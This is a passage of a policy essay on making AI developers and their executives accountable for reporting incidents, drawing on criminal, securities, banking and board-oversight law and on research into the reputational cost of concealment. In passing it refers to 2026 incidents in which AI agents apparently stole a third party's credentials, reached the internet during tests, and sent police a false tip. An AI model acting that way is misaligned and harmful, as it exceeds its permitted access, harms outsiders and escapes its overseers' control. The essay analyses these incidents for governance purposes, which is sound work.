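A jury convicted Loh and Chu in November 2023 of conspiracy and failure to report. In June 2025, a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38, and fined them $12,000 and $5,000 respectively. Gree USA had already pleaded guilty and accepted a $500,000 fine as part of a $91 million settlement that also covered two related companies. The court's judgment, *USA vs. Charley Loh* (2025), ordered Loh to surrender by 15 September 2025. Both men have appealed, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

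Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025) describes this as the first case in which corporate executives were convicted of failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Congress passed the Act in 1972, and the sentences came almost 13 years after the men should have reported. Before this case, few executives can have thought they were likely to go to prison for failing to report, whatever the statute allowed.

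The prosecution of Olympus, which makes medical scopes, shows a way to punish non-reporting without proving intent to conceal. US law treats a medical device as misbranded if its maker has not filed required reports about it, and shipping a misbranded device is a crime. In 2018, Olympus and Hisao Yabe, a former senior manager responsible for regulatory matters, pleaded guilty over missing and late reports of infections. Yabe's offence was a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison.

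A legislature could adapt this idea by making it an offence to release a model while a required report about it is overdue. This would give executives a personal reason to file overdue reports before a launch, but it would not cover research models that a company never intends to release.

### Joseph Sullivan and the crime of concealment

Executives can also commit a crime by hiding an incident from a government investigation. The best-known example is Joseph Sullivan, the Uber security chief whom federal prosecutors charged after the company's 2016 data breach.

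Judge Margaret McKeown set out the facts in the appeals court's opinion, reproduced in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to it about the company's encryption. When hackers took unencrypted data in much the same way, he and his colleagues had them sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. He then approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. A year later, he told Uber's incoming chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

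A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing an agency's proceeding and of misprision of a felony. Obstruction carries up to five years in prison and requires proof that the defendant knew of the proceeding and tried, for an improper purpose, to influence or impede it. Misprision means knowing that someone has committed a felony and concealing it. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he received three years' probation.

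Sullivan argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him for failing to disclose information that he had no personal duty to disclose. The Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions in March 2025, and again in an amended opinion that November. Uber had a duty to disclose, and the court saw no reasonable possibility that the jury had convicted Sullivan without finding that he wilfully caused Uber to breach that duty. The court did not decide whether an employee without a personal duty can obstruct an investigation just by staying silent.

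Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that jurors should have received an instruction on the link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Court's docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the justices were due to consider the petition at a conference on 25 June 2026.

The reasoning matters for AI developers because the state laws put the duty to report on the company. An executive with no personal duty to report could still commit a crime by deliberately stopping the company from telling a federal investigator what it must disclose. Relabelling the incident might not help, because the court rejected the argument that Uber could make the hack lawful by authorizing it afterwards in a contract.

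But the case would apply to few of the incidents of 2026. Misprision requires a completed felony, and an AI agent cannot commit one. The obstruction statute requires a pending federal proceeding, so a state investigation would not count. The federal law against falsifying records, which Cruise admitted violating, is broader, but it requires a false record and an intent to obstruct. An executive who privately decides not to report an incident before anyone asks about it would probably not violate any of the three laws. A state could close this gap by making it a crime to knowingly conceal a reportable incident, even if no investigation had begun.

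### Officers who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be convicted without proof that they knew of the violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipments of mislabelled and substandard drugs, although the jury had not convicted the company itself. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, was fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted, but the Court held that he was guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so.

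Later sentences have been heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, each received three months in prison after a 2010 salmonella outbreak that sickened nearly 2,000 people. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers and said they did not know the eggs were contaminated. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that officers can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Slabe adds that the Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. When the punishment is severe, the courts presume that the state must prove fault. Australia's workplace manslaughter laws are harsher but require fault. Slabe, who worked on them as a policy adviser, says officers face up to 25 years in prison if their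 negligence causes a death.

The doctrine could not be used against an AI executive today, because breaking the state reporting laws is not a crime. A legislature would have to create a minor offence of failing to report and then extend it to officers with power over reporting. The main advantage is that those officers would gain nothing from staying ignorant. Under such a law, OpenAI's leaders could not have defended themselves by saying they didn't understand the message board, though they could have argued that they had no realistic chance of acting sooner.

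But a chief executive cannot check millions of transcripts the way an officer can inspect a warehouse for rats, and Acme's president had also received a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. Punishing an executive who had paid for good monitoring and still missed an incident would be hard to justify, so an AI version of the rule should include a defence for officers who took reasonable precautions.

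### Signatures and assigned responsibilities

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each periodic financial report in writing. Knowingly certifying a false report carries a penalty of up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if done wilfully.

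The first chief executive to face trial under this law was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a healthcare company that had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Even when an executive has signed a false report, prosecutors still have to show that the executive knew it was false.

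Another provision of Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this difficulty. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive give back a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the executive did nothing wrong. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million under this provision.

Britain took a different approach after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager in charge of that area if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Senior managers must also disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

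Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, was banned from senior financial posts under these rules for approving a letter from the bank that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced his fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. The regulator argued that he had acted recklessly, which is a lower standard than intent to deceive.

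Regulators can also use the regime to punish poor management. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank managed a supplier properly. TSB's move to a new computer system had locked customers out of their accounts in 2018, and the bank itself paid £48.65 million.

An AI law could combine American-style signed certification by executives with a British-style list of each executive's responsibilities. Each developer would name one executive responsible for incident reports. Each quarter, that executive and the chief executive would certify that they had reported every incident they knew about, describe how the company had searched for others and list the borderline cases they had decided not to report. A false entry in that list would be easier to prove than a false claim that no incident had met the threshold.

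### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors rarely decide whether to file an incident report, but Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, requires them to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention and to act on what it shows. The duty comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real attempt to create such a system or knowingly ignored its warnings. Any damages go to the company.

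*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading example of a board that failed to oversee safety. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no process for receiving reports about it. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records to show that the board's minutes contained no regular discussion of food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed his suit to proceed, and the case settled for $60 million.

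A weak oversight system is usually enough to protect directors. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) describes a suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, a software company whose board had given cybersecurity to two committees. The committees met and discussed the risk but did not report to the full board before the attack. The court dismissed the suit because this failure did not amount to bad faith. But in 2025 the same court allowed a claim against the board of a drug company that had no process for showing directors warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration.

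OpenAI's main companies are Delaware corporations, and its board has a safety and security committee. Judging by the SolarWinds case, its directors would probably defeat a suit over the warnings that were not escalated in May and June. They would face a greater risk of liability if a similar failure happened again, because they now know that alerts did not reach the people who could stop a test.

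California's SB 53 may increase directors' risk of personal liability, even though its fines are small. Delaware courts apply the duty of oversight mostly to the risk that a company will break the law, and are reluctant to second-guess business decisions. A legal duty to report incidents therefore makes it easier for shareholders to argue that the board should have monitored those incidents. In 2023, a Delaware court also held that executives owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a head of research who ignored repeated alerts might be liable too.

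These suits may do only so much to get incidents reported. Investors in a private AI company may not want to damage it by suing, and directors may respond mainly by adding paperwork instead of improving supervision. A law could be more specific and require the company to send directors every incident report and every management decision to overrule a recommendation to report.

### Individuals in AI law

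SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws set fines for large developers that fail to report, but no penalties for executives. Article 101 of the EU AI Act likewise fines the provider. Under the European Code of Practice, companies should allocate responsibility for serious risks among their managers and board, but the Code sets no fine for a manager who fails to carry out that responsibility.

Executives can sometimes be personally liable under more general laws. California courts have held individuals liable under the Unfair Competition Law for practices they personally took part in. The Attorney General could therefore try to sue an executive who directed a company to break SB 53, seeking up to $2,500 per violation. The state's suit against OpenAI names no individual defendants.

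California came closest to requiring officer certification with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Under an earlier version, a false statement would have been perjury, but State Senator Scott Wiener removed the criminal penalty after opponents said it could send engineers to prison. SB 53 also dropped the requirement for a signed statement.

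Slabe's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would apply only to companies, although he argues that a conviction also damages the careers and reputations of the people who run them. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act imposed criminal liability for wilful violations, but only in connection with its emergency power to suspend a model.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida is trying to hold an AI executive liable for harm under existing consumer law. On 1 June 2026, it sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. Six of the claims concern ordinary ChatGPT users, including children and people in distress, rather than incidents that OpenAI failed to report to an authority.

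They are assistance to mass shooters, encouragement of suicide, public humiliation of professionals who relied on false answers, loss of critical thinking, addiction among minors, and collection of children's data without parental oversight.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went into production. It also alleges that he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful conduct. These details matter because Florida courts generally hold an individual liable for an unfair or deceptive practice only if they took a direct part in it, so being chief executive is not enough by itself.

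The suit has ten counts. According to the ABA Journal, it accuses OpenAI and Altman of unfair and deceptive trade practices, and also includes claims for negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The fraudulent misrepresentation claim is against OpenAI alone. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was adding safeguards for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents.

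Altman may be able to challenge the case before a court considers any of this. He lives in California, and Florida courts often lack jurisdiction over an out-of-state executive who acted only on a company's behalf, except in cases of fraud or other intentional wrongs. No court appears to have ruled on the claims against him yet.

If Florida succeeds, other states could use the same theory against an executive who personally approved a misleading statement about an incident. The theory would be less useful against an executive who said nothing, because Florida's case depends on what Altman and his company did and told the public.

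### Who pays the executive's penalty

Companies usually protect their executives from the cost of lawsuits. Delaware lets a company cover an officer's legal fees, settlements and fines if the officer acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of what the company cannot. Policies normally exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final judgment, and most civil cases settle before then.

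*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases, over about 25 years, in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. More recently, insurers paid the $237.5 million that settled an oversight suit against Boeing's directors.

If a company or its insurer pays the chief executive's $3.4 million fine, the fine no longer gives her a reason to report the incident. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act addresses this problem by barring a company from paying an officer's fine for bribery. An AI law could include the same rule and extend it to insurers. It should probably still let a company pay for an executive's legal defence, since otherwise only the rich could safely take the job.

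Insurance cannot usefully cover prison or bans from office, so these penalties keep their deterrent effect. They are also harsher than financial penalties, and enforcers use them less often.

### Scapegoats, ignorance and resignations

Personal liability can fall on the wrong person. Investigators find it easiest to prove a case against somebody who handled the incident and wrote about it, and that person is often a middle manager. Sullivan told Uber's then chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed the agreement, but prosecutors charged Sullivan and not Kalanick. Sullivan is a poor example of an innocent scapegoat, because he did much more than follow orders and he misled his own colleagues. Still, other security chiefs noticed that he was the one prosecuted.

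In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, the first time it had brought such a case against an individual security chief. According to the law firm Frantz Ward, the SEC alleged that public statements about SolarWinds' security contradicted internal presentations that Brown had prepared. The SEC dropped what was left of the case in November 2025. Because Brown's candid presentations were used as evidence against him, safety staff elsewhere have a reason to write less down.

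A law that punished careless decisions could easily penalize the on-call OpenAI employee who advised on 27 June that a test could continue. That employee may have had minutes to decide and no knowledge of the message board. The NRC's policy is more sensible because the commission typically takes no action against an employee when poor training or procedures caused the mistake. An AI law could reach the same result by applying only to people who can halt a test or file a report.

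Executives can also protect themselves by avoiding knowledge. If the law punishes only knowing failures to report, a chief executive may prefer to hear about incidents late and in vague terms. The nuclear rules reduce this problem by requiring staff to inform an officer, and the Park doctrine removes it by making officers liable regardless of what they knew. But officers who can go to prison for a missed report will want to report everything, and the authority may then struggle to find the serious cases.

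Personal liability may also deter good people from taking the job. In a 2024 survey by the security company BlackFog, 70% of security leaders said that stories of colleagues facing personal liability had made them think worse of the role. This is weak evidence that they would leave or refuse such a job, and many of them presumably stayed. But AI developers recruit from a much smaller group of safety specialists, and a company that cannot find an experienced head of safety may appoint someone more compliant.

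### Does personal liability change conduct?

Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century banks. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when managers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New laws protected married women's property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep extending bad loans, which hides losses.

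The timing of a banker's wedding probably had little to do with how honest he was, so the comparison is fairly convincing evidence of cause and effect. But it concerns the risk of losing a family fortune, and modern executives have insurance against most of that risk.

Michal Barzuza and David Smith found a similar pattern in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014). Nevada gives directors and officers unusually strong protection from lawsuits, and companies incorporated there were more likely to restate their accounts, a sign that the original figures were wrong. But companies choose where to incorporate, and those more inclined to misreport may prefer Nevada.

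The evidence for requiring executives to sign off on disclosures is weaker. In 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya et al., 2007) found that the certifications had no noticeable effect on share prices. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust, so the requirement could still have made executives check their accounts more carefully.

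Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the Senior Managers Regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator a favourable answer, and the survey had no comparison group.

These studies suggest that executives take fewer risks and hide fewer losses when their own money is at stake, and that a signature alone changes little. None of the studies measured incident reports. Whether executives would also report more AI incidents depends partly on whether reporting an incident exposes them to a penalty for it.

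### When the chief executive refuses to report

Suppose a developer's safety lead concludes that an incident meets California's reporting threshold and recommends in writing that the company report it. The chief executive refuses, nobody files a report, and the state discovers the incident 90 days after the deadline. The table shows who would be held accountable under current law and under the other rules if they were adapted to AI.

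| Rule | Chief executive | Safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No personal penalty; the company owes up to $1 million | No personal penalty |
| Duty on officers, as in nuclear power | Liable | Liable too, if an officer, unless they know the state has the facts |
| Crime of wilful non-reporting, as in the Gree case | Liable if they knew a report was due | Probably not liable, having tried to report |
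| Concealment, as in the Sullivan case | Liable after misleading an investigator | Liable only after helping to mislead one |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Liable, having had the power to file | Not liable if powerless to file |
| Assigned responsibility, as in British banking | Liable if refusing was unreasonable | Liable if responsible for reporting and did not take reasonable steps |
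| Board oversight duty | Liable to the company if acting in bad faith | Unlikely to be liable after raising the alarm |

The nuclear rule, Section 206, is hard on a safety lead whose boss refuses to report an incident. It makes no exception for an officer in that position, who must go to the regulator personally. A similar rule for AI would bring more incidents to light, but few people would comply without strong protection from dismissal. SB 53's whistleblower rules offer some protection, provided that the employee reports to one of the recipients they cover.

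A chief executive's refusal to report is not always wrongful, because they might have legal advice that the incident falls below the threshold, as a state official said the Hugging Face attack did. Honest reliance on that advice would usually be a good defence under a rule that punishes only knowing or wilful failures. It might not be a good one under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, so the doctrine is a poor fit for a threshold as vague as California's deception category.

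A federal energy rule in the eCFR has better wording for this case. It penalizes a director, officer or agent who "willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" a violation, whether or not the company is also penalized. Generally, only people who knew that the company was not complying can be imprisoned. An AI law with similar wording would apply to a chief executive who ordered staff not to report an incident, but not to a safety lead who argued against that order.

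The law could also require a record of any refusal to report. It could let the safety lead file a short provisional report without permission, and require a chief executive who disagrees to sign a statement of reasons and send it to the board. If the reasons were honest, neither person would face a penalty, even if a court later decided that the incident had been reportable. A chief executive could still appoint a safety lead who never recommends a report, so the company should have to tell the authority whenever it replaces the safety lead, and the authority should be able to interview the one who left.

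## What disclosure and concealment cost a company's reputation

An executive who hides an incident may never be fined or tried, but the company still needs customers, investors and researchers. If the concealment comes out, losing their trust can cost the company far more than any penalty in the state AI laws. However, investors tend to react strongly only to some kinds of wrongdoing, and most of the breakouts of 2026 resemble the kinds they largely ignore.

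### How lost trust becomes lost money

Customers who distrust a developer buy less or demand stricter terms. A bank that lets AI agents into its payment systems, for example, might insist on its own monitoring and expect a lower price to offset the expense. Investors who no longer believe what managers tell them want a higher return for the risk, so the company has to pay more to borrow or give up more shares to raise the same amount. Safety researchers may leave. Cloud providers and testing contractors can add conditions to their contracts, and regulators may look harder at everything else the company does.

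The reputational penalty is the value today of all these future losses. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists usually estimate it from share prices, using a method called an event study. They first work out how a company's shares normally move with the market. They then calculate the abnormal return, the part of a day's change that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

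R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. The constants α and β come from the company's past returns. Suppose a share falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, and that α is 0 and β is 1.5. The expected return is −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $2.5 billion. If investors expect $400 million in fines and damages and $100 million in repairs, the other $2 billion is the estimated reputational penalty.

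This figure is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes any errors in them. Investors may also learn from the news that a product is worse than they thought, which lowers the company's value even if they trust its managers as much as before. Many shares move 1% or 2% on an ordinary day, so researchers have to average over many companies to detect a loss of that size.

This makes the method hard to apply to frontier developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when their incidents came out in the summer of 2026. Meta was, but its hack was a single event at a company that earns most of its money from advertising.

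### Who was harmed matters more than the size of the fine

The largest estimates come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. About a quarter of the loss corrected for share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and expected legal penalties explained another 9% of the loss. The paper attributes the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, a penalty more than 7.5 times the legal one.

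The penalty was larger for companies that rely heavily on implicit contracts, promises that customers and suppliers have to take on trust. A developer's assurance that it closely watches its agents is one such promise. But the study could include only companies that the authorities caught, so the 38% overstates what a company would expect to lose by misreporting.

American cases often involve years of leaks, announcements and lawsuits, so it can be hard to tell what investors are reacting to. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids much of this problem by using British cases from 2001 to 2011, when regulators normally said nothing until they had finished an investigation, then announced the misconduct and the fine together. Across the 40 announcements that remained after cases with leaks or other confusing news were removed,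 shares fell by an average of 1.68% over three days, and the reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

Shares fell 2.62% on average in the 26 cases where the misconduct had harmed the company's own customers or investors. In the 14 cases where it had harmed outsiders, for example through lax checks on money laundering, they rose 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

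Pollution also mostly harms people who don't trade with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that shares of American companies fell by an average of only 0.62% on news of a violation. Legal penalties were larger, at 2.26% of the company's market value. The reputational part of the loss was indistinguishable from zero, and the fall in share price depended mainly on the size of the eventual fine or damages award.

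These results make sense if reputation means how people expect a company to treat those it deals with. Investors who learn that a company polluted a river may think it behaved badly without expecting its customers to leave.

### Does hiding an incident cost extra?

Cyberattacks offer the closest comparison between disclosed and hidden incidents. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one.

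For a company worth $100 billion, disclosure would therefore cost $700 million and exposure $3.6 billion. Both figures are far larger than California's maximum fine of $1 million. But a company that relied on these averages would expect to lose less by staying silent whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6).

The true threshold is probably higher, because managers appear to withhold the worse attacks and disclose the milder ones. Some of the 3.6% loss comes from the severity of the attack, and the company would have lost that much even if it had disclosed the attack. If disclosure would have cost 2%, silence would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was below 56%. The data show that companies under-report serious attacks, but not how much of the loss is a penalty for hiding them.

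The researchers also estimated that managers tend to disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, since it came after the victim's own notice.

### AI incidents that hurt outsiders

Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police was harmed as a customer of the developer involved, so investors would barely react if they treated these incidents like the British and environmental cases.

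In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that fines should be much higher for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers or investors, because market penalties for harming outsiders are so small. The state AI laws set the same maximum fine whoever is harmed, so a developer whose agent attacks a stranger may face little pressure from either fines or the market.

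When a company's AI agent steals a stranger's credentials, the reputational loss is probably larger than in the British cases, but nobody has measured it. Depositors learn very little about the safety of their own savings when their bank fails to stop money laundering, whereas the AI company's customers learn something about a product they may have trusted with their own passwords and files. They could reasonably treat the attack as a warning. The warning would be weaker if the attack was mainly carried out by a research model the company never released, as OpenAI says of the Hugging Face attack.

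A company that hides harm to outsiders can also wrong its own investors. In six of the 26 British cases involving customers or investors, the company's offence concerned the timing of its announcements to the market, and the researchers counted late announcements as harm to investors. A listed developer that delayed disclosing a serious break-in could be in the same position, and its investors might not forgive the delay even if they would have forgiven the break-in.

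There is some evidence that investors already worry about AI harms. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looks at how share prices in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release varied with ratings of how well companies manage environmental, social and governance risks. Companies with low ratings did 4 percentage points worse than those with high ratings, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The difference came mainly from ratings for data privacy and security, where the likely victims are often a company's own customers.

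*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, about 21%, after AI incidents at American financial companies. This estimate deserves less weight because the study covered only five companies, so unrelated trouble at one or two of them could explain much of the result.

### What listed companies tell their investors

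Listed companies almost never identify their AI incidents in the reports they file with the SEC. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

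| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology involved and the type of harm. The incidents that companies disclosed had usually affected their accounts or led to legal proceedings. They included a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at General Motors' Cruise.

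To check their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures. The result changed little when they left out the companies with the most incidents or used a search window of up to 24 months.

This is good evidence about what companies report in their filings, but not about whether they conceal incidents. The database relies on media reports, so all 307 incidents were already public. The researchers did not search earnings calls, press releases or company websites, and they don't suggest that the companies broke the law. A chatbot's mistake may matter a great deal to the person it harmed without mattering to Alphabet's shareholders. The sample also leaves out private developers such as OpenAI, and four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the incidents. It includes only seven substantive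 disclosures, too few to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than minor ones.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied a more lenient test to a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. They checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk at all. They used AI models to label the incidents and filings and checked samples by hand. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

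When companies did mention the risk of an AI system failing, they usually described it as a danger to themselves. For 245 of 383 such incidents, the passages named nobody else who might be harmed. This matches the share-price evidence, because companies warn investors about harm that could end up hurting the company. A reporting rule that covers only what matters to investors would therefore miss many of the incidents that are most important to other people.

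### Who answers for an AI incident

Reputational pressure also depends on whether anyone accepts responsibility. *From Incidents to Insights* covers 962 incidents in the same database and finds that a public response is no more likely when there is an obvious culprit. The same organization both built and ran the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a recorded response.

Companies that did respond, usually to a journalist or regulator, often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors than advertised pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

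The identity of the victim also seems to matter. Microsoft responded to the racist output of its chatbot Tay with a blog post, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organization. These are only a few cases, and the press chose which ones to cover. Still, Hugging Face could analyse the attack on its systems and publish the results, while a member of the public harmed by an AI system usually lacks the evidence and the audience to do the same.

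### OpenAI's deadline and other voluntary promises

Before the state laws took effect, developers had published very little about how they would report incidents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, looked for each leading developer's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans with thresholds for escalation, though these appear to have failed the following May.

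The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to disclose AI safety incidents within six to twelve days, and that it disclosed six new incidents with the pledge. The deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours. OpenAI also pledged to disclose incidents publicly, whereas the reports California receives are confidential.

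The value of the promise depends on when the period starts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met a six-day deadline five days early if the period began when responders found the stolen credentials, but would have missed it by about seven weeks if it began when another team saw agents on the internet.

OpenAI cannot be fined under the state reporting laws for missing its own deadline. But its public promise gives journalists and customers a simple standard to hold it to, and breaking that promise could support a deception claim under the consumer law California is already using against the company. The promise may also put pressure on rivals, since a large customer choosing between developers can now ask Anthropic or Google for the same commitment.

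Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also signed an agreement to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute said it was unclear how they had put this into practice. Telling a rival in confidence probably damages a company's reputation less than telling the public, so members may share more. But the public can't hold a member to the agreement if it can't tell when that member withholds information.

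### The penalty for candour

A company that discloses an incident attracts scrutiny that a silent company avoids. The Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic after it told them about its model's false tip, and California is suing OpenAI partly over incidents the company acknowledged.

In theory, silence should look worse than this. Suppose customers know every developer has had incidents but not how serious they were. The developer with the mildest record will disclose it to stand out. Customers then assume the silent developers have worse records, so the one with the next mildest record has a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this unravelling.

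Silence can protect a company's reputation if customers aren't sure that the company has anything to disclose, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers have had a serious incident and 25 of them disclose it. The other 75 developers are silent, and 25 of those are hiding an incident. A customer who picks a silent developer at random has a one in three chance of picking one with a hidden incident, so silent developers look much safer than those that disclosed.

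Now suppose that 95 of the 100 have had an incident and, again, half of them disclose it. About 90% of the developers that disclose nothing have also had an incident, so the customer gains almost nothing by avoiding those that disclose. The penalty for disclosure therefore shrinks as people learn how common incidents are. METR's list of 44 cases at several developers helps people learn this, and regular industry-wide figures would help more.

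Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. But a company can disclose a risk in a single sentence written by its lawyers, so investors may be rewarding vague warnings as much as real openness.

McGregor wanted companies to contribute their own incidents to the AI Incident Database, but he writes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. His experience suggests that few companies will be candid out of goodwill alone while their competitors stay silent.

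### Public registers, naming and common rules

A public register would list reported incidents and name the companies involved. There is some evidence that such publicity makes companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after owners had to include safety records in their financial reports. They also cite research showing that AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

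In both cases, however, much of the information came from government mine inspectors and independent auditors, whereas AI developers report their own incidents. If an honest report put a company's name in the news the next day, many companies would report less, or describe their incidents in ways that kept them below the reporting threshold.

A register could reduce this problem by listing every large developer, including those that reported nothing, with the number of agent runs each had carried out, so that a suspiciously clean record would stand out. The authority could publish the details of an incident once the developer had fixed the fault and the victims knew about it.

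Naming only the companies that reported incidents late, falsely or not at all would make concealment, rather than disclosure, damage a company's reputation. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied a similar practice, in which the US workplace safety agency issued press releases naming employers it had fined heavily. Other employers broke fewer safety rules afterwards. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

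The British evidence also supports naming penalized companies. Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the fine, so the publicity from a $1 million fine might hurt a developer far more than the payment. The effect would probably be weaker for the biggest companies, whose shares fell proportionally less in the study, and for incidents that harmed only outsiders.

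Like a large fine, public naming gives a company that has already missed its deadline more reason never to report. An authority could deal with this by naming companies only after a formal finding and by stating whether the company came forward late or was caught. It should also avoid naming a company for an honest mistake about a threshold as vague as California's deception category.

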